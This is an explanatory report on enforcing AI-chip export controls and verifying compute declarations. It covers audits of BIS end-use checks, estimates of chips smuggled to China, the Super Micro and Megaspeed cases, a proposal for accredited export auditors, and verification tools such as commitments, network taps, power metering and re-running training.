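The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), compared 642 post-shipment verifications with 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. That is one verification for about every 14,600 exports. Yearly verifications ranged from a low of 62 in 2022 to a high of 238 in 2023.

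The 9.35 million exports were goods of all kinds, so the ratio does not show how often BIS checks AI chips. When the same office made a similar comparison in another audit, BIS objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk to national security.

The audit found that 99 of the 642 verifications stayed open in BIS's case system for months or years, and that officers had never carried out 23 of those. The goods in the 23 cases were worth $1.75 million in total, about the price of 60 advanced AI chips, but the public version of the audit blacks out what types of goods they were.

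The other 76 remained open mostly because a specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows five days for this after a bad result and ten after a good one, but half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of these delays, BIS failed to put Chinese companies on its internal watch list in 13 cases and failed to open a preliminary investigation in five. Managers learned of the backlog from the audit. The case system could not alert them to overdue checks, so they would have had to open each record to find them.

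BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations but disputed the conclusion that it had not taken adequate action in China, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. That objection to the wording is fair, but a check deters violations only if a bad result has consequences, and in these cases the consequences came late or not at all.

### How officials chose what to check

A companion audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), examined how BIS selected checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 to find goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. BIS was mainly worried about goods travelling through other countries, which is also how many AI chips are thought to reach China.

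Eight BIS specialists used shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose which checks to make. Most did not know about or use the agency's main guide to high-risk transactions. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, and another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded why they had chosen a particular shipment. They searched millions of records by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

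BIS defended its selection by noting that almost 20% of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus did not have a favourable result. But 94 of those 132 results were "unverified", and only 38, or 6% of all the checks, showed signs of a violation. The specialists had picked these shipments because they looked risky, so the results do not show how common violations were among other shipments.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would encourage officers to rush. The office replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. BIS's worry is reasonable if the target is a number of visits, but a target for detection probability would be harder to meet by rushing, because a careless visit is less likely to detect anything.

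Poor records would also limit what an outside auditor could learn from these visits. Of the 157 checks that the office reviewed, 111 had no supporting documents in the central system. Specialists later supplied documents for 79 of these, but they could find no records for seven, not even the officer's report.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Inspectors may report few missing chips because few are missing or because inspections fail to find them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, independently estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It does not include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

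Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale in China.

| Estimate | How Epoch AI made it | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Added up alleged cases, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Multiplied the number of sellers in China by sales per seller | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
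| Combined | Averaged the two, with more weight on diversion | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have discovered. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 100,000 smuggled chips were known, the total would be 400,000 at a 25% discovery rate, a million at 10%, and 125,000 at 80%. No one has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

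The resale estimate is also uncertain, because its inputs range widely. For 2024, it is based on 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the lowest figures gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's resale estimate also uses CNAS's approach and some of its figures, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three.

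Two contested cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up most of the evidence for diversion. They account for 252,000 of the about 282,000 H100 equivalents alleged to have been diverted in Epoch AI's database, or 89%. Epoch AI says these allegations may be exaggerated, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power. If that is roughly right, an auditor who picked 100 of the world's AI chips at random, weighted by computing power, would have a 95% chance of picking at least one smuggled chip. Drawing that sample would require a complete list of the world's AI chips, which does not exist.

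Trade and procurement records provide more direct evidence, but on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, so an auditor who read only the contract titles would probably have missed them.

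C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. An auditor who sampled shipments in proportion to their value would seldom pick one that small. C4ADS believes its figures are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

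### The Super Micro case

Super Micro is an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder (Yih-Shyan Liaw), a manager in its Taiwan office (Ruei-Tsang Chang) and a contractor (Ting-Wei Sun) with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and posed as the servers' final user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China in about three weeks of April and May 2025.

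Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang had not appeared in court by then, and the allegations against both remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

The case is important for auditors because the buyer allegedly prepared for two inspections. Super Micro's compliance staff carried out the first, in August 2025. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas at the buyer's storage sites after the real servers had left for China. They allegedly reused some of the replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors have not said publicly whether the replicas deceived the government inspectors.

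*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the government inspection to December 2025. According to the summary, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data centre space.

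If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the servers and read their labels would have found a perfect match. To find anything wrong, the inspector would have had to switch on some of the servers, which at a warehouse might mean bringing a power supply or choosing a few machines to test elsewhere.

An auditor could have tested the false leases without inspecting any servers. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. If each chip needed 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, the buyer would have needed about 96 megawatts to run them all. The auditor could have asked the landlords and the electricity company directly whether the buyer had a supply that large.

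Super Micro's compliance team raised concerns, but it had a conflict of interest because its employer stood to lose a very large customer. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

Other suppliers' staff have also faced charges. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (Associated Press, *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China*, 2026). *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) links the investigations to stricter checks by Nvidia. Stricter checks may help, but a supplier's checks are less reliable if some of its own employees may be involved in illegal exports.

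### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, unexplained. The dispute is about this gap, and nobody has publicly shown that inspectors saw fake equipment.

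An auditor would expect a stock balance to reveal a gap like this, but the gap does not prove that the chips went to China. Nvidia may have visited some sites before the last deliveries arrived, or missed a warehouse. Megaspeed may have legally sold some of the chips to another company. Some may have been waiting for installation, since a letter published by Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 relays a report that US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously.

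A third-party auditor could test these explanations by comparing the sellers' lists of serial numbers with the chips in the racks. If 37% of the chips on the sales list were missing, checking seven chips picked at random from the list would give a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Explaining a gap of this size could take months.

The auditor would also have to establish who owns Megaspeed, because ownership could affect whether the company was allowed to have the chips, even if every one were in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes Megaspeed as the former 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, and says that American and Singaporean authorities were examining whether Megaspeed had passed restricted chips to China. C4ADS found a complicated network of owners who may have links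 to China.

Megaspeed was also a large customer of the company that counted its chips. The letter from Senator Cotton's office says that Megaspeed accounted for nearly 2% of that company's worldwide data centre sales in one year.

A supplier's inspection may also come too early. Epoch AI lists 2,400 allegedly smuggled chips in a $120 million order, which was so large that Nvidia inspected the site. The stated purpose was to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Such an inspection cannot rule out a later resale.

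### Testing chips before they leave for China

The January 2026 policy that allows some chip exports to China also requires third-party testing. It covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which BIS would normally have refused to license before. According to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, the chips pass through the United States for testing and incur a 25% tariff there.

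A laboratory test can confirm a chip's model and performance. This is useful because the policy covers only certain less powerful chips, and an exporter might otherwise describe a faster chip as an H200. But the test takes place before the chip goes abroad, so it provides no evidence of who receives the chip or how they use it.

For those questions, BIS relies on other conditions, including buyer screening, certificates and stronger security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. In December 2025, American authorities broke up a network that had used falsified end-user certificates, among other methods, to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs to China, according to Centre Law Group.

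If the laboratory recorded the serial number of every chip it tests, an auditor in China could later start from a list that neither the exporter nor the buyer wrote. BIS could also use the list to check whether exporters stay within the cap on sales to China.

### A proposal for accredited export auditors

BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year on all kinds of goods, and has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that private companies take over much of the checking. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. In the paper, Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, summarises work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

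BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt an export from licensing if an approved auditor monitored it. The auditor would write an audit plan for BIS to approve, visit the importer's sites and report signs of a violation. BIS could penalise an auditor that did not carry out its plan. Accounting firms, inspection companies, manufacturers and new businesses could apply for accreditation and would compete for customers.

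For AI chips, an auditor would mainly make random visits to data centres, count the servers and examine a few of them closely. Grunewald would also let auditors develop cheaper methods. This could encourage useful innovation, but competition might also favour less thorough auditors. The importer would choose its auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system, and BIS accreditation would not remove the auditor's incentive to please the importer.

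BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself or by repeating some of their visits. If it repeated 20% of the visits, as the engineering colleges did in the Gujarat trial, it would make about 170 extra visits a year for every million chips, equal to more than a tenth of the checks it now carries out.

BIS would also have to act on what the auditors found. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three full-time employees could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. He points to BIS's experience with its Validated End-User programme, in which it vets companies, receives their reports and coordinates visits. But BIS left 15% of the post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong open for months or years. With 840 new reports a year for every million chips, BIS would need a system to identify which ones required a response.

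### What 70 inspections a month would achieve

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The programme would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price. The cost per visit would be:

$2,500,000 ÷ (70 × 12) ≈ $3,000

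That might cover an inspector who lives nearby, but it seems low for a team that has to fly in and test servers. Even at $15,000 a visit, though, audits would cost only $12.6 million a year, or about 0.025% of the purchase price. The percentages assume that a million chips cost $50 billion, or $50,000 each.

The number of visits depends on how many sites hold the chips. The summary of the proposal does not give this number, but the other figures imply a range. If auditors arrive at random times and visit each site r times a month on average, the chance that a site gets no visit in six months is:

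e^(−6r)

This is 5% when r is about 0.5, or one visit every two months. Seventy visits a month would then cover 140 sites with about 7,100 chips each. On a fixed schedule of one visit every six months, the same number of visits would cover 420 sites with about 2,400 chips each, but operators would know when to expect the auditor.

Spreading the chips over many smaller sites would raise the cost. If a million chips were spread over 1,000 sites, random visits every two months would mean 500 visits a month. At $3,000 each, the visits would cost $18 million a year, still less than 0.04% of the chips' purchase price.

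The average can also be high even if auditors never visit some sites. Suppose 97 large sites hold 970,000 chips and 300 small ones hold the other 30,000. If auditors made all 70 monthly visits to the large sites, they would have about a 96% chance of visiting the site of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They would meet the target without ever visiting the small sites, which together hold about 40 times the number of H100s needed to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold. BIS should require a minimum chance of a visit at every site.

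The estimate also assumes that a visit to the right site exposes the problem. That is realistic if half the servers are gone. But if a site had lost 1% of its 7,100 chips, one from each of 71 servers, counting the servers would not reveal the loss, and closely inspecting 20 chips chosen at random would have only an 18% chance of finding any missing.

### How the proposal would have worked in the two cases

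In the Super Micro case, the Southeast Asian buyer would have hired the export auditor. If the prosecutors are right, the buyer's executives were helping to deceive inspectors, so they would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient firm. Even an honest auditor might have accepted the replicas if it only counted servers. If half the servers were replicas, testing whether five randomly chosen servers worked would have had a 97% chance of exposing at least one replica.

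Timing would have been the other difficulty. If auditors had visited a site at random times, once every two months on average, there would have been a 70% chance that they missed the three weeks in which $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. But the purchases continued for about two years, so an audit in the first year could have stopped later orders even if it recovered no servers.

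For Megaspeed, the proposed rate would mean nine or ten visits a month for 136,000 chips, at a cost of about $340,000 a year. If the auditor had chosen sites from Megaspeed's own list, it might have found all 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued and seen nothing wrong. It would also have needed the exporters' shipment records to find the gap between the two figures.

The proposal requires auditors to report evidence that suggests a violation, but even with those records, a lenient auditor could dismiss 50,000 unexplained GPUs as a bookkeeping problem and not report them. BIS could prevent this by requiring auditors to report any gap above a fixed amount of computing power that the importer could not explain within, say, 30 days.

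## When the audited company controls the records

A compute declaration has the same weakness as Megaspeed's own list of sites, because the audited company writes it. The case against relying on audits of such declarations has four premises:

1. The auditor draws its sample from a list.
2. The provider writes the list.
3. A random sample cannot include anything that is missing from the list.
4. The auditor checks each item it picks against more of the provider's records.

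If all four are true, an auditor can sample perfectly, find no errors, and confirm a declaration that is false or incomplete.

### Which premises an auditor can weaken

The auditor cannot weaken the third premise, but compute accounting may still show that something is missing if some chip-hours don't match any declared job.

The first premise is easier to weaken, because the auditor can sample chip-hours instead of jobs, as it would when looking for misdescribed training. Any unlisted job must have used some chip-hours, so Northlake would have to lie about how those hours were used instead of just leaving the job out, and the auditor would have some chance of detecting the lie. This only works for chips the auditor knows about.

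An auditor can weaken the second premise more when checking chip shipments than when checking how chips were used. Chip makers, carriers and customs offices all keep their own records of chips, but few outsiders record what a chip computed, apart from a cloud company that rents it out. Most proposals for stronger audits therefore target the fourth premise, by giving the auditor evidence the provider did not write or can no longer change.

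### Two data centres with the same logs

Two hypothetical data centres, Alder and Birch, have 4,000 H100s each. Their logs are identical and internally consistent. Both show a single 60-day training run at 40% of the chips' rated speed, for a total of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Alder's log is true. Birch's engineers reached 50% of rated speed, finished the run in 48 days and used the other 12 for a job they never declared. They then rewrote the log to show 60 days at 40%. The hidden job used:

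4,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.50 × 12 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

If that job was further training of the same model, the true total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold.

An auditor who visits both sites a month later will find the same number of chips and the same logs at each. Birch's electricity bill may be slightly higher, but warm weather could explain that. If nobody outside Birch recorded what its chips were doing, the auditor cannot tell the two sites apart, however large the sample.

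The sites did differ while the hidden job was running. On day 49, Birch's chips started running different code, and their pattern of power use probably changed. The job produced a file that someone had to store, and some employees must have known about the job. An auditor can use these traces only if someone recorded them at the time or is willing to talk about them later.

### Four ways a declaration can fail

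| Failure | What Northlake might do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered records | Log 40% utilisation when the chips reached 50% | Measurements from a device Northlake does not control |
| Omitted jobs | Leave a training run out of the log | Chip-hours or network traffic that no declared job explains |
| Omitted sites | Rent a second cluster through another company | Chip sales, cloud customer records, energy data, employees |
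| Access too narrow to judge | Show the auditor only monthly averages for one site | The terms of the audit itself |

Birch combined two of these failures, since the false utilisation figure made room in the log for the omitted job.

Narrow access differs from the rest because the auditor knows about it and can qualify its conclusion or decline to give one. However, readers may take a clean opinion on one site to cover the whole company.

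The other three failures correspond to goals that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets for checking compliance with a treaty. This working paper from the research organisation RAND, which has not been peer reviewed, points out that a dishonest party will choose whichever violation is least likely to be detected. Suppose an audit has a 95% chance of detecting altered records, a 90% chance of detecting an omitted job and a 20% chance of detecting an undeclared site. A provider that knows this will use an undeclared site, so the audit has only a 20% chance of catching it, and better log checks would not raise that chance.

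A provider could also hide a little computation by each method. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for this by setting a stricter limit for each type of violation, such as half the overall limit.

### When the developer owns the cloud

A cloud company that rents chips to Northlake loses money if it bills for too few chip-hours, and Northlake will probably complain if billed for too many. An auditor can therefore put some trust in a bill that both companies accept.

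A developer that trains models in its own data centres receives no outside bill for the computing. One department may charge another for it, but both report to the same managers. Google develops models, owns data centres and designs many of its own AI chips, so even the chip designer's records are internal.

Common ownership also makes reporting duties less reliable. Baker and colleagues suggest that authorities could expect cloud companies to notice and report their customers' violations, and treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity. If the cloud company and the customer are the same business, that business would have to report itself.

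The remaining outsiders, including the electricity company, the foundry and the building contractors, don't normally see which jobs the chips run. For a company like this, the auditor would have to rely on employees and on its own measuring devices instead.

### Ranking evidence by who produces it

The table ranks evidence by how hard it would be for the provider to falsify, starting with the hardest. The order is a matter of judgement.

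| Who produces it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | A count of racks, readings from its own power meter | Covers only what the auditor measured, and when |
| An outsider with little stake in the result | Electricity bill, customs entry | Seldom shows what the chips computed |
| A supplier or customer | Cloud bill, chip maker's sales list | The company may want to protect its business with the provider |
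| The provider, in a form it cannot change later | A daily log with a commitment held by the auditor | May have been false from the start |
| The provider, on request | A log file sent during the audit | The provider can tailor it to the question |
| The provider, as a summary | A declared total | Contains almost nothing to test |

The evidence that is hardest to falsify is often the least detailed. An electricity bill is more trustworthy than Northlake's job log, but only the log describes the training run, so an auditor would use the bill to check the log.

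Employees are hard to place in this ranking because they depend on the provider for their salaries, but some may have strong reasons to report a violation.

### Fixing records in advance

A provider can make a cryptographic commitment to a record, which fixes its contents without revealing them. It runs the record through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single digit in the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically construct another file with the same hash.

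Suppose Northlake sends the auditor a hash of its job log every evening. In August, the auditor asks for the log of 14 April and runs it through the same formula. If the result matches the hash received in April, Northlake has not changed the log since then. Northlake therefore cannot wait to see which days the auditor picks and then rewrite those logs, and the auditor would notice a missing hash. However, the hash will still match if the log was already false when Northlake hashed it.

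Birch could pass this test by writing its false log every day. It could pass even if it had to commit to a copy of the partly trained model every evening, because its training was ahead of the declared schedule and it could save each copy and send its hash a few days late.

Baker and colleagues describe a partial remedy. The auditor supplies a random number that the provider has to use in its next stage of work, for example to set the order of the training data, so the provider cannot produce the results before the auditor reveals the number. If the auditor issued a new number every day, Birch could no longer get days ahead. But it could still finish each day's declared work in 19.2 hours and use the other 4.8 for the hidden job.

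### Copying network traffic

To fix a record that is also true, the auditor needs a device of its own in the data centre. A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes one design in detail. The document is a 2026 working draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and it asks readers to look for mistakes. The system would work as follows:

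1. A glass splitter sends some of the light in a network cable to the auditor's tap.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the auditor. The provider receives the same hashes and recomputes them, to check that the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The provider stores the traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it.
4. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the provider has to bring the matching data into a sealed room at the data centre.
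5. Computers belonging to the provider, the auditor and a third party check the data against the hashes and re-run the work. Only a short, agreed answer leaves the room.

The auditor can sample from the list of hashes, which the provider did not write and cannot edit. If the provider cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check.

According to Baker and colleagues, taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but these connections carry terabytes per second, and companies would have to redesign advanced hardware to fit the taps. Connections between servers carry less, roughly 100 gigabytes per second, but a tap that saved all of that traffic would still fill 518,400 one-terabyte drives during a 60-day run. Baker and colleagues therefore propose saving only a random sample. One ten-thousandth of the traffic would fit on 52 drives.

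Cankaya mainly proposes tapping the slower connections that carry users' requests in and answers out. This suits chips that run finished models, because an auditor can monitor them in groups of a few hundred. For training, the monitored area might have to include the whole cluster. At Birch, a tap at the edge of the cluster might have shown little if the data for the hidden job arrived with the declared data and the resulting model never left.

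To check for a hidden model, the auditor could have the provider fill all the machines' memory with random data, then check random parts of it. The provider would have to delete any hidden model to make room for the data. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of machines and hours for its disks. Engineers have begun early experiments.

A provider might also try to get information past the tap, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below about a thousand bits per second, not to eliminate them. At that rate, it would take about 50 years to smuggle out a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters. But a hidden model could still send out answers, because a thousand bits per second is about 125 characters of text per second.

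Even with a complete record of the traffic between chips, the auditor would have to work out what the chips did. According to Baker and colleagues, showing from that traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job is an unsolved problem.

### Measuring power

Power sensors avoid the problem of reading traffic, but it is difficult to estimate computation from power readings. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. They propose three ways to use the readings.

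The simplest method is to use the sensors only to count the hours when chips were active. The auditor then calculates how many hours the declared work would have needed if run efficiently, and asks the provider to explain the rest. If 50% is the best achievable utilisation, Birch's declared run needed 4.6 million of its 5.76 million chip-hours, which leaves about 1.15 million unexplained. But Alder would get the same result only because it ran the job at 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues recognise that honest providers could fail this test, and suggest giving them technical help to become more efficient.

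In the second method, the auditor estimates the number of operations from the power itself. Birch performed 25% more operations than Alder, so the auditor could tell them apart with a precise enough estimate. The energy per operation depends on clock speed, temperature, number format and how often the chip uses its memory, so the auditor would have to model all of these for each type of job.

The third method compares the pattern of power use with the one expected from the declared job. This seems the most promising for Birch, where the pattern should have changed when the hidden job started. A provider might be able to disguise the new job by imitating the old pattern, and researchers don't yet know how easy that would be.

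More precise power measurements require more sensors. One meter for a whole building is cheap, but it also measures cooling and other equipment. According to Baker and colleagues, metering each chip separately could require millions of devices worldwide, while metering each rack would require fewer but leave more uncertainty. The auditor would also have to check for hidden cables and generators that bypass the meters.

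### Re-running sampled work

An auditor can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model during training. The auditor picks two consecutive snapshots at random, repeats the declared training from the earlier one and checks whether the result matches the later one.

Suppose Northlake saved a snapshot every hour for 60 days, and 5% of the 1,440 hours in its record are false. An auditor who re-ran 59 hours picked at random would have a 95% chance of including a false one. That would take 236,000 chip-hours, or 98 days in a secure facility with 100 similar chips. If Northlake had saved a snapshot every minute, the auditor would need to re-run only 60 randomly picked minutes of training, which would take about 40 hours in the same facility. But Northlake would have to store 86,400 copies of a 200-gigabyte model, about 17 petabytes.

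A match does not prove that the provider did the work as declared. Someone could invent snapshots and data that fit together, or join parts of two different runs. If one of the 1,440 hours contains a false join, 59 random checks have only a 4% chance of including that hour. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. They warn that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and that new ways of faking records may appear.

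Even if a company reports honestly, an auditor who reruns its calculations may also not get exactly the same results, because chips round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Cankaya reports exactly reproducing the results of a model with four billion parameters, using a record of the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. That test involved running a finished model, and training a much larger one would be harder to reproduce.

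Re-running would not expose Birch, because Birch did carry out the training it declared. The method is good at finding altered descriptions of a job, but the auditor cannot re-run a job that is missing from the records. A provider could also try to account for unexplained chip-hours by declaring the same job twice or adding pointless calculations to its code, so the auditor should check for both.

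### What exists and what it might cost

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) proposes combining commitments with a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. Computers there could check sensitive data without showing it to either side.

| Proposal | Built or tested | Still a design | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
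| Commitments | Standard methods in computer security | A routine for committing to compute logs | Harack and colleagues call the technology very mature |
| Network taps | Commercial devices, including 60 at the Frankfurt stock exchange | Taps that both sides trust; a way to identify jobs from traffic | Cankaya requires deployment in weeks or months, for under 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally under 1% |
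| Power sensors | Ordinary meters; laboratory tests on single chips | Reliable estimates of computation for a whole cluster | Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months |
| Re-running | Limited experiments with faked training records; exact reproduction of a small model's output | A secure facility that both sides trust | Harack and colleagues expect checks on data centres to be possible within a few years, with serious effort |

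These figures are Cankaya's requirements for an acceptable system, not a supplier's quotes. At $30,000 per H100, Northlake's 4,000 chips would cost $120 million, so the monitoring equipment would have to cost less than $12 million, and ideally less than $1.2 million. Harack and colleagues say the cost, difficulty and time of deploying the network approach widely are still unknown.

The shorter timescales are open to doubt. Baker and colleagues list specific technical problems, most of which were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of designs, about the price of 140 H100s. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

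However, an audit of one company may not need such strong protection. All three works are about agreements between rival states, where a government, its chip makers and its cloud companies might conspire. An auditor that trusts the chip maker could read the chip's own counters instead of estimating computation from power use.

Some AI chips also have a security feature called confidential computing that lets them sign a record of the program they ran. Harack and colleagues think an inspection system based on this feature could spread quickly because the hardware already exists, but Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers to find ways around current versions. The feature may still be good enough for ordinary commercial audits until the more ambitious devices are ready, since the provider in such an audit is less likely to have a government's hackers helping it.

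### Finding jobs and sites that nobody declared

None of these devices helps at a site the auditor does not know about. The auditor has to find such sites through people and companies the provider does not control, starting with the chip makers and their sales records.

If cloud companies identify their customers properly, an auditor could ask each large one whether Northlake, or any company it controls, had an account. Financial auditors similarly ask banks to confirm a company's accounts. The auditor could then find a rented cluster that Northlake left out of its declaration. Northlake could use shell companies to evade this check too, and the check would miss any chips that Northlake owned.

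An authority could also require the owners of large clusters to register them, then look for unregistered ones. Baker and colleagues list several sources of leads, including satellite images, suppliers of specialised equipment and news of construction projects. Inspectors could also examine a building's layout during construction to check for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements because a determined owner could get around them, for example by putting a data centre underground or underwater.

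Energy data could help in the same way. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 4,000 hidden chips would need about 4.8 megawatts, and an electricity company might notice a warehouse using that much. But if the developer spread the chips over ten sites, each would need only 480 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will become nearly as efficient as training in one place, so checks will have to include small data centres too.

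Whistleblowers could report any of these violations, including a hidden site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes unusually ready to use, because they need no new technology. Large AI projects also involve many people. Meta's paper on Llama 3, for example, named 529 contributors.

Employees need both the information and the opportunity to report. Someone who maintains servers may not know what Northlake declared, so the auditor could show them the relevant part of the declaration and ask whether it matches what they have seen. Baker and colleagues suggest regularly sending many employees to an office that the auditor controls, so that the employer can't tell from a visit who has reported something. Financial rewards can also encourage people to report. Whistleblowers to the US financial regulator can receive 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, and the regulator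 awarded them about $600 million in 2023.

The main weakness of relying on whistleblowers is that a provider can limit how many people know about a hidden run. If 50 people knew and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With five people, it would be 10%. Automation could make such small teams more practical. Loyal colleagues may also influence one another, in which case their chances of reporting would not be independent.

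### Why providers object to wider access

Providers have good reasons to withhold some of what an auditor might want. A thief could copy a model's parameter file and use it, and training code can reveal methods that were expensive to develop. Under the framework of Baker and colleagues, companies would have to declare both, along with training data and data from the model's use, but only through systems meant to keep the contents secret.

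Most checks, however, do not require access to the company's secrets. An auditor can count chips, read power meters and collect daily hashes without seeing any code. When it needs to examine a model, it could do so in a sealed facility that releases only a short answer. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used confidential computing for safety tests. Nuclear researchers likewise built devices that examined data from warheads and gave inspectors only a yes or no.

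A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, could go further, but it is still slow. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. With 17 billion requests a day, that would still allow almost 4.8 million violations, and the estimate would not cover requests missing from the records.

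Customer privacy is harder to protect. A cloud company may have promised never to read its customers' data, and a chatbot company may prefer to delete users' questions quickly. If either company has to keep its traffic in case an auditor asks for it, hackers have more to steal, even if no auditor ever looks at it. Cankaya would keep the data inside the provider's facility and let the provider reproduce some of it on demand instead of storing it. The auditor could also ask for shorter storage periods, but would have less time to discover a problem.

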